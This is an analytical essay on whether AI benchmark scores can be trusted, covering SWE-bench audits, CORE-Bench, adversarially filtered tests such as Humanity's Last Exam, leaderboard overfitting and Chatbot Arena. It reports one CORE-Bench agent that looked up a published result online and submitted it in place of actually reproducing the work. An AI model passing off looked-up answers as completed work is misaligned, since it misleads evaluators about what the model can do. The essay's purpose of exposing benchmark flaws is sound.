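Testing a model on new and altered questions shows when a score doesn't carry over, but someone has to read the questions and solutions to find out why. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. Its 500 tasks are real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests taken from the original programmers' work.

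By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task did not mention. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features the description omitted.

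Flaws like these make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found contamination, which makes them look better. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. Each model reproduced details of some original repairs, and Gemini reproduced one when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

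About 82 of the tasks are flawed, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The 93.9% that Paul cites therefore includes at least about 50 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought were extremely hard or impossible to pass fairly. The model need not have memorized the solutions to all of them, since a good programmer can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. Still, above about 84%, a higher score increasingly depends on knowing or guessing what the original programmers did.

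The audit also has limits. A model that can recite a repair has seen it, but the recital doesn't show how much that exposure raised its score. Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 tended to fail, the audit was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes had found less contamination. The best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and it retracted the recommendation. An automated pipeline with human oversight had flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers had flagged 249. The best model failed only about 144 tasks, so even by the lower count it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests that accepted incomplete repairs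 could explain some of these passes, but the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

The drop from 93.9% to 77.8% therefore combines at least three effects: longer tasks, less contamination and a different set of faulty tests. Nobody can infer a loss of general ability from it without separating them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail that includes audit results, hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. The second score would be especially useful because a model that owed its lead to the flawed tasks would lose that lead on the cleaned set.

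### What an audit found in CORE-Bench

Nadgir and colleagues audited CORE-Bench Hard by reading records of what agents had done on each of its 45 tasks, using language models to flag suspicious steps and checking many of them by hand. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer without rerunning the paper's code. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a graph, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colour order. An agent could answer another by counting rows in a data file. The team also found errors in 15 tasks, four of which were among the 20 that didn't require rerunning the code. One error was an answer key that gave the lowest value on a graph when the question asked for the highest.

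The designers could hardly have found most of these faults before the benchmark was saturated. Weak agents had often got stuck installing old software, so they never reached the point where a shortcut or a wrong answer key would matter.

The team removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added 10 new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. The original benchmark had 20 shortcuts, available in nearly half its tasks, but agents still scored highly without them. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the shortcuts that the agents could not really reproduce papers.

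The same study shows how much a score can depend on the harness. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in a harness called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI, with the same reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, so the harness was not simply bad. For GPT-5.1, switching between two versions of Codex CLI changed accuracy by about 40%. On their *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the benchmark's maintainers declared it solved after an outside researcher submitted a better harness for a model they had already tested and they corrected some grading errors. A jump that comes from a better harness is not a gain in the model's ability, but it is fitting to the test only if the harness would not help on other tasks.

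People who read the records mostly find what they have decided to look for. The agents also had full web access and could look up many of the papers' results. In one run, an agent whose data folder was empty searched for the published figure and submitted the wrong one. If it had found the right one, only someone reading the record would have known that it hadn't reproduced anything.

Records of models' solutions can also show differences that scores no longer show. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had judges compare pairs of solutions to questions that strong models already answer correctly. These comparisons predicted capability better than a baseline did, but the advantage shrank when the researchers kept only questions that almost every model could solve.

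### Evidence from outside any benchmark

A developer can fit a model to a benchmark because the benchmark's answers and format are known. Training data can't contain the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so recent results on such problems are unusually good evidence that rising scores on tests such as FrontierMath reflect real ability.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had fallen. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months to December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all, fell on November 20 to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models.

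In August 2026 *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* gave a sceptical explanation of earlier results of this kind, sorting them into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Counterexamples would matter because a search can find one without much insight. But djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. New uses of known techniques are harder to count, and much human mathematics would also belong in that category.

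A count of successes leaves out the failures. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% and fully solved about 6%. These rates are extraordinary for problems that had defeated specialists, at an estimated $100 to $1,000 per result, but they don't allow anyone to predict that the model will solve the next problem it receives. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research, which leaves open how often it can do so and on which kinds of problem.

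Older literature is another source of error. Quanta Magazine reported that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years before, and their status changed because someone found or checked the solution. A forgotten paper can have the same effect on a score as a leaked answer key. The risk is much smaller for the 100 most-discussed problems, since specialists would have noticed a proof of something as well known as the Riemann hypothesis.

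DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that releasing hundreds of unread manuscripts "pollutes" the field. They have not moved any goalposts, since they first argued that proof is a social process in 1979, with Alan Perlis. They may well be right about what mathematicians need, but their argument is about the value of the proofs to a community. It gives no reason to think that a system that proves new theorems has merely been fitted to a test.

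Evidence from outside a benchmark can be as ordinary as timing people's work. Nadgir and colleagues also had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an AI agent. Across 50 sessions, working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything after the initial setup. The participants were co-authors of the study and knew which sessions used the agent, so the estimate may be biased. But it directly measures how much time the agent saves, which a buyer would want to know and couldn't learn from a score of 97.4%.

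### Can anyone prove what a heavily trained model can do?

Schmon's point about optimisation histories rests on the broader claim that a benchmark has to be validated separately for each system it is used to test. Similarly, an eye chart is a good test for most patients but useless for one who has memorised the letters. The GSM1k results fit this account well, since they showed that GSM8K scores were sound for some model families and inflated for others.

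*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) puts a similar idea into a formula. The power of a test item $j$ to tell leading models apart is

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)\,(1 - z_j)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the capability of the leading models, and $z_j$, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models have come to know the item or its format. The function $\phi$ makes items count most when their difficulty is close to the models' level. An item with $z_j = 0.5$ keeps half its power, and one with $z_j = 1$ has none. The formula gives each item a single value of $z$ for the whole field. If Schmon is right, it needs a separate value for every developer.

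The argument may rule out too much if it is applied strictly. Every new model has a new training history, so a test validated for one model would not count as validated for the next. Validating it for the new model would take a second test, which would itself need validating for that model, and so on. For a model trained on most public text and vast numbers of practice problems, this process might never end, and no claim about its abilities could be proved.

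However, the regress stops at evidence that does not depend on the training history. Freiesleben and Zezulka's first condition for generalizing from a score is that the test data be independent of the model. An evaluator can meet this condition without knowing what the model trained on, by writing the questions after training has finished. Similarly, people could accept that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not in Claude's training data without first validating the problem as a test item.

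Heavy training also doesn't by itself count against a claim of capability. A student who solves new problems after doing a thousand practice problems has learned to solve that kind of problem, and the same is true of a model. Training undermines a claim only where the claim goes beyond what the new questions cover. New word problems can show that a model drilled on word problems can solve them, but an evaluator has to test the model on invoices to learn whether it can handle those too.

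So capability claims about heavily trained models can still be proved to the ordinary standard of empirical evidence, if they are specific enough to test. But under Schmon's argument, evidence that a benchmark is valid for one model can't be carried over to another. A developer can't cite a study of GSM8K on 2024 models to support a GSM8K score from a model trained since. The Codex CLI result suggests that even a software update may require a new check.

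Capability is hard to tell apart from fitting to the test when only the developer knows what the system was trained on and new questions are expensive to produce, as with tests of work that takes experts weeks. Schmon proposes a short "Validity Transfer Report", in which a benchmark's makers would set out the assumptions behind applying it to a new system. Checking those assumptions would require developers to disclose whether they had trained on the benchmark's questions, on imitations of them or on its format, because few outsiders can find that out for themselves.

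## What happens when test questions are chosen because models fail them?

When a benchmark is saturated, its designers can make it hard again by keeping only the questions that models get wrong. One way is adversarial filtering, in which designers remove from an existing set the questions that a chosen model, the adversary model, answers correctly. The other is to collect questions with a model in the loop, where people write new questions, see at once how the model answers, and submit the ones it fails. Both methods reliably lower scores, but they also change what a score means, since a model can get a question wrong because it is hard, because it is ambiguous or because the answer key is wrong.

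### Adversarial filtering and the AFLite algorithm

Researchers began filtering test questions because programs were using shortcuts to pass language tests. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People writing these questions often created contradictions by adding "not", so a program could do well by looking for that word and ignoring the first sentence. Researchers call these accidental clues artifacts.

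Rowan Zellers and colleagues tried to avoid wrong answers that programs could easily spot when they built SWAG (2018), a multiple-choice test in which a program picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. A language model wrote many more wrong endings than the test needed, and the team kept those that its classifiers could not tell from the real one. Within months, Google's BERT model scored about 86%, close to human performance. In 2019, Zellers's team repeated the process with a better text generator and with BERT as the classifier to produce a new test, HellaSwag. People scored above 95% on it, and the best model scored below 48%. GPT-4 reached 95% in 2023.

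SWAG's method was expensive, because it needed surplus wrong answers and a newly trained model in every round. Sakaguchi and colleagues designed a cheaper one, AFLite, for *WinoGrande* (2019), a large collection of pronoun puzzles modelled on the Winograd schemas. AFLite works on a finished set of questions, as follows:

1. The adversary model converts each question into a list of numbers, called a representation, that summarizes what the model has extracted from it. Sakaguchi's team first trained a model called RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 questions, discarded those, and used the trained model to represent the other 47,000.
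2. The algorithm splits the remaining questions at random into two parts.
3. It trains a weak classifier, such as a logistic regression, on the representations in one part and uses it to predict the answers in the other.
4. It repeats the splitting and training many times, then gives each question $i$ a predictability score:

$$p(i) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } i}{\text{number of all predictions for } i}$$

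5. It removes the questions with the highest scores, provided they reach a set threshold, and returns to step 2 with what is left. It stops when a round turns up too few predictable questions or when the set has shrunk to the intended size.

For example, *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applied AFLite to questions about the order of events, using 20 logistic regression classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. If 10 of the classifiers were tested on a question and nine predicted its answer correctly, the question would score 0.9 and AFLite would remove it. If only seven did, it would score 0.7 and stay.

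The rationale is that a classifier this simple can't reason, so any question it gets right probably contains an artifact. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras et al., 2020) argues that earlier methods could remove only biases researchers already knew about, while AFLite also removes those nobody has noticed. Models trained on the filtered data did better on data from other sources, which suggests that the filter removes misleading clues.

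This reasoning has a gap, because the weak classifier works from the representations of a strong model that was trained on the same kind of question. If RoBERTa has the ability the test is meant to measure, its representation of a sentence may already contain the answer, and the weak classifier only has to extract it. AFLite would then discard the question because of that ability.

### Questions written to defeat a model

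Yixin Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI, a language-inference test published in 2020, in three rounds. A crowdworker received a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and had to write a sentence for which that answer was correct but the model would give a different one. The worker saw the model's answer immediately and could try again. Other people then checked the sentences that had fooled the model. The model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the other two, and the team retrained it before each new round on the questions collected so far.

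The checking mattered because it left more than a third of the model's apparent failures unconfirmed in the first round and about half in the second. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writers on about 30% of their sentences, but the checkers confirmed real errors on only 18% of all the sentences. In the second, the figures were about 17% and 8%.

The best-known test of this kind, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), is much harder. It has 2,500 questions, mostly in mathematics and the sciences, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts. *Nature* published a version of the paper as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A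 question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions met this condition, and reviewers and later clean-ups reduced them to 2,500.

When the exam launched in January 2025, every model tested scored below 10%. OpenAI's o3-mini, released soon afterwards, reached 13.4%. The exam's designers acknowledged that the low scores were "partially by design". Even the models used to filter out questions they could answer scored slightly above zero, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The designers warned against reading much into small changes near zero.

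By late November 2026, the top two scores on the Scale Labs leaderboard were 54.8% and 46.5%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers only the 2,158 questions without images, had shown a best score of 55.5% in August. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page listed the exam among its legacy tests, and the company's overall index instead used a set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. The questions are public, so contamination may explain part of the rise in scores since launch. But the questions were not screened against the newer models, and the best of these now correctly answer many questions that every model failed in 2024.

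### What filtering does to scores and rankings

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough experiment on adversarial filtering. It used 18 adversary models, from small ones to the strongest then available for such tasks, to filter the same four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA test common sense with multiple-choice questions. The researchers changed AFLite so that its weak classifiers learned only from training questions, which kept the test questions from influencing the classifiers that scored them. They then trained each of the 18 models in full and tested it on every filtered version, averaging over repeated runs.

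Filtering made the tests harder for almost every model, and filtering with stronger adversary models made them harder still. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After the team filtered it with a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less, perhaps because models were not yet close to saturating them.

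Filtering disrupted the rankings more. On MNLI and SNLI, the order of the models changed greatly depending on which model served as the adversary. On the other two tests, the stronger models still tended to score higher, but their order was not stable. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining questions may be so hard that models are mostly guessing. With every model scoring between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Either interpretation is a reason not to trust the ranking when choosing between models.

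The filter also hurt the adversary model more than other models. When the team ranked models on a test filtered with one of them, that model usually fell several places and never rose. Adversarial NLI showed a similar pattern. In its second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing. RoBERTa, the adversary model, scored markedly lower because people had spent days looking for sentences that led it to the wrong answer.

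Five people had labelled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and the original designers had kept a question if at least three agreed. Phang's team found that the stronger the adversary model, the less these people had agreed about the questions left after filtering. Such questions may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment can't show which. The team point out that ambiguous questions can be useful in a test that asks models to predict the distribution of human answers. But all these tests accept only one answer as correct, so a model gets no credit for a reasonable answer that two of the five people chose.

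The models in the study were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the team had too few human-written tests to draw firm conclusions about that method. The team suggests filtering with several different models, which should make the test less unfair to any one of them. Humanity's Last Exam does roughly this. But using several models would not remove the excess of disputed questions, because it appeared with every strong adversary model the team tried.

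Samuel Bowman, one of Phang's co-authors, and George Dahl had already explained in 2021 why such rankings could mislead. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, they argued that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A new model can top a filtered test by making different errors from the model used to filter it, even if it doesn't make fewer overall. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, with no overlap. On a test made of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 100%. On a test made of the second model's failures, the scores are reversed, although both models answer 90% of the original 1,000 questions correctly.

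Bowman and Dahl also objected that filtering can remove whole parts of the task, which is a problem of construct validity. If the adversary model handles negation well, filtering removes questions about negation from the test, and a later model that cannot handle negation at all will lose no points for it.

### How faulty questions accumulate

Even a good model is almost always marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. Keeping only the questions a model fails therefore removes sound questions but leaves nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and the model used for filtering correctly answers 90% of the 900 valid questions. It fails the other 90 valid questions and all 100 faulty ones, so the designers keep 190 questions, of which 53% are faulty.

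In general, if a fraction $e$ of the original questions have wrong keys and the adversary model is right on a fraction $a$ of the valid ones, the faulty share of the filtered test is

$$f = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

This assumes that the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. With 10% of the original questions faulty, the result depends heavily on the strength of the adversary model:

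| Adversary model's accuracy on valid questions | Valid questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 100 | 11% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

Filtering questions with a weak adversary model does little damage to a test, but after filtering with a very strong one, most of the remaining questions are ones the designers got wrong. These faulty questions also lower the highest possible score. A perfect model would score 47% on the 190-question test, and a reader unaware of the filtering might conclude that the model got most questions wrong.

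Human review can break this pattern, as it did in Adversarial NLI, but the hardest questions are also the hardest to review. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. If only 3% of the exam's 70,000 submissions, or 2,100, had wrong answer keys, and the models matched none of them, those questions would have made up 16% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers.

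### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Several groups have since checked the exam's answers. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for literature research, reported in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse used both human experts and AI analysis, and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

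The exam's designers responded with their own audits. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore come from how many experts have to object. These rates are still high for an exam designed to have unambiguous answers.

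The exam's physics questions seem to have a similar problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well AI monitors can check physics reasoning, required questions with reliable answers and took them from the exam. The researchers closely reviewed 99 of them and found that 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Because the sample is small, the true error rate for questions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%.

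The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts checked every question, the team compared the official answers with repeated attempts by leading models, and its own experts made the final decisions. They judged 668 questions sound and repaired 1,143. Another 689 remained uncertain, many of them in fields where a correct answer was hard to establish. The 1,143 repaired questions include some whose only fault was in the accompanying explanation, so the figure is not a count of wrong answers.

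The team's test scores, which cover the questions without images, can be used to estimate the more relevant number, the share of questions whose wording or answer the team changed. GPT-5.2 scored 10 points higher on the repaired exam than on the original, and 38 points higher on the changed questions. Its score on the other questions should not have changed, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives the same figure for four of the other six models in the comparison. Some of the changes only fixed notation, so 26% is better read as an upper estimate of the share with serious faults.

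One repaired question concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, but the official answer was less than 100%, because different calculations on a chip round numbers differently. A model that gave the correct theoretical answer was marked wrong, so the question met the condition for inclusion.

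If many faulty questions were chosen only because their answer keys were wrong, they should be fairly easy once corrected. Zhai and colleagues' results fit this. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 got 52% of the altered questions right, compared with 43% of the whole exam, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 47%, compared with 36%. The comparison is imperfect because the whole exam still includes the uncertain questions, and experts who had seen the models' answers may have favoured those answers.

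Estimates of 15% to 29% are well below the 53% in the worked example, probably mainly because the models of 2024 were weak at expert questions, which puts the exam nearer the upper rows of the table. The same procedure would be much riskier with today's models. The exam's organizers seem aware of this and now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they correct with the help of outside experts, so that researchers can switch to it when models reach what Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling" of the original. If 15% to 25% of the answers are wrong, that ceiling is roughly 75% to 85%. A score far above it would suggest that a model had memorized the answer key, as with SWE-bench Verified.

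### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman argued that researchers trying to counter hype about AI had begun to understate what systems could do. Some cited failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. For example, in a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, adding a distracting sentence to a passage sharply lowered the scores of reading programs. People still often cited this result after much better programs had appeared. Others cited results on adversarial tests as if they were typical, without mentioning that the designers had chosen the questions because models failed them.

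Bowman accepted that hype was a real problem, but he was also concerned about false reassurance. Experts who say that systems can't do something they plainly can will lose credibility, and people who believe them will be unprepared for the harm that capable systems might cause. When Humanity's Last Exam launched, for example, anyone who took scores below 10% as a measure of how far AI was from expert knowledge would have expected progress to take much longer than it did.

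Defenders of adversarial tests can accept most of this. They reply first that the tests are meant to leave room for improvement, not to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Evaluators who want to compare the best models need questions on which those models might differ, and a saturated test has few of them. The argument is sound, but it supports using filtered tests to compare models, and Phang's team found those comparisons unstable. It works best if none of the models being compared resembles the adversary model.

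They can also point out that some of the faults have remedies. Researchers can repeat the collection over many rounds with new adversary models, as on the platform Dynabench. Designers can also require that people find the questions easy, as in the ARC-AGI tests. People scored 94% on *WinoGrande*, for instance, which they could not have done if a large share of its answers were wrong. Humanity's Last Exam cannot be checked this way, because few people can answer more than a handful of its questions.

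Another defence is that rare failures can matter. If a company says that its model never gives a dangerous drug dose, a single confirmed counterexample refutes the claim, and a deliberate search will find one far sooner than random testing would.

### Existence and frequency

Once someone has checked the answer key, a low score on an adversarial test shows that the model gets some questions of this kind wrong, but not how common those failures are. A model that fails 1% of ordinary questions and one that fails half of them would each score about zero on a test built from its own failures.

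To estimate how often models fail, one needs to know how many questions the designers discarded. Nie's team recorded how often writers fooled the model, and the fall in confirmed errors from 18% to 8% is more informative about its reliability than its score on the finished test. For Humanity's Last Exam, all the models failed about 19% of submitted questions, including faulty ones. Even these rates come from questions written by people trying to make models fail, which most ordinary users aren't trying to do.

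Researchers can instead choose questions regardless of whether a particular model fails them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses 544 prompts that people find simple and would be surprised to see a leading model get wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which required consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. A test made only of the prompts they got wrong would not have shown how often they fail simple prompts.

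## Do secret test questions prevent fitting and saturation?

Designers can also protect a test from contamination by using a held-out test set, whose questions or answers they keep secret. But a test is useful only if evaluators report scores on it, and every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A developer who collects enough scores can use them to fit a model to the test, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

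### How scores give away hidden answers

Adaptive overfitting is easiest to see in contests on Kaggle, a website where companies offer prizes for solving prediction problems. Contestants receive the test items without the answers, submit lists of predictions, and see each list's score on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a contestant could climb the leaderboard without looking at the items at all. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the attack has three steps:

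1. Submit many lists of random answers. Each will score about 50%, and roughly half will score slightly more by luck.
2. Discard the lists that scored below 50%.
3. Answer each question with the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

Suppose the test has 4,000 questions. The remaining lists have about 2,025 right answers on average instead of 2,000, so each is right on any given question about 50.6% of the time. This advantage is tiny, but the lists make their mistakes independently, so a majority vote combines their advantages. After 200 random submissions, the majority vote gets about 55% of the questions right. After 1,000, it gets about 61%. On new questions it would still get 50%, because the attacker has learned only some of the answers to this test.

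In general, the false gain is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of questions. It doubles with four times as many submissions and halves with four times as many questions.

Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit and rounds the scores slightly. It also computes the public leaderboard on only part of the test and uses the rest for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard based on 4,000 of 12,000 answers. The leaderboard score rose well above 50%, while the same submission scored about 50% on the other 8,000. Splitting the test therefore protects the final ranking, but the public leaderboard is still misleading while the contest runs.

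### Two ways to limit the damage

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes a method they designed called the reusable holdout. The developer has a training set, and the evaluator keeps a secret holdout set of the same kind. When the developer asks how good a model is, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the model's scores on the two sets. If the scores roughly agree, the algorithm reports the training score, which the developer could already calculate. If they differ by more than a threshold, the model has probably overfitted the training set, and the algorithm reports the holdout score with random noise added.

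For example, with a threshold of 3 points, if a model scores 90% on the training set and 89% on the holdout set, the algorithm reports 90%. If the model scores 90% and 80%, the algorithm reports a score near 80% and counts this as a correction. It stops answering after a fixed number of corrections. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted models the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size, so ten times as many questions allow about a hundred times as many corrections.

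Blum and Hardt cite a similar limit on any practical algorithm that tries to give an accurate score for every submission. Their own method, the Ladder, avoids the limit by showing a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point and a best score of 80%, a submission scoring 80.6% leaves the display at 80%, while one scoring 81.4% changes it to 81%. Random lists rarely beat the previous best by the required margin, and each one that does makes the next success less likely, so the attacker learns very little.

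Without such a rule, the worst-case error grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the worst-case error without the rule by 10, but the Ladder's bound by less than 1.3. They also proved that no method can do better than $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. The gap between the Ladder's bound and this minimum matters mainly for the size of the test, since halving the bound takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times as many for the minimum.

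In practice, a contestant can weaken the Ladder by opening many accounts and collecting a separate set of scores through each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that applies the margin to each place on the leaderboard instead of to each contestant.

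### How often does it happen?

Adaptive overfitting seems to be much rarer in real contests than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, and found little of it. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the private data. Overfitting would produce the opposite, and the difference could be due to chance. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results in more than 100 Kaggle contests and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Models also kept their old order on the rebuilt ImageNet test, which fits the same pattern.

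Blum and Hardt's suggested explanation is that contestants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule themselves. This is reassuring about people who are trying to solve the problem, but it applies less to companies whose sales depend on a leaderboard and which can afford to test many versions of a model.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

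Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, has no answer key to steal. A user types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site calculates a score for each model from millions of votes. Yet when Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they found that a few large companies had ways to raise their scores that others lacked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller competitor that had submitted its own models, and they disclosed this.

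The site let selected companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a 95% margin of 20 points either way, the highest score would on average have been about 20 points too high through luck alone. In practice the variants also differ in quality, so part of the benefit comes from choosing a better model, which is legitimate. Votes cast after the choice would correct the error due to luck, but not the advantage of a variant that suits the site's voters unusually well.

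In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputes several of the findings. One concerned two entries of the same model, which scored 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is true, but it supports the argument about selection, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. LMArena also said that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger companies submit more because they develop more models.

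Companies could also train on data from the site, even though its questions have no official answers to leak. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 29.7% between them. When they trained models on varying amounts of this data, increasing its share of the training data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions.

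LMArena defended pre-release testing in a statement quoted by The Decoder, writing that if it helps models suit people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on what the score is used to show. A high score is fair evidence that the site's users like a model's answers, however the company achieved it. It is weaker evidence that the model is good at law or programming, though many readers of the leaderboard used it to judge such skills.

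Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap how many variants a company can test at once, for example at three. They also pointed out that nothing guaranteed the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. The site, now called Arena, requires providers under its April 2026 policy to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release, and it removes any model that turns out to be different.

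### FrontierMath and the people who could see it

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a mathematics test that models could not have memorized. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. The mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

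The first 300 problems came in three tiers. Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 is for graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of early research. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each condensed weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI said at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

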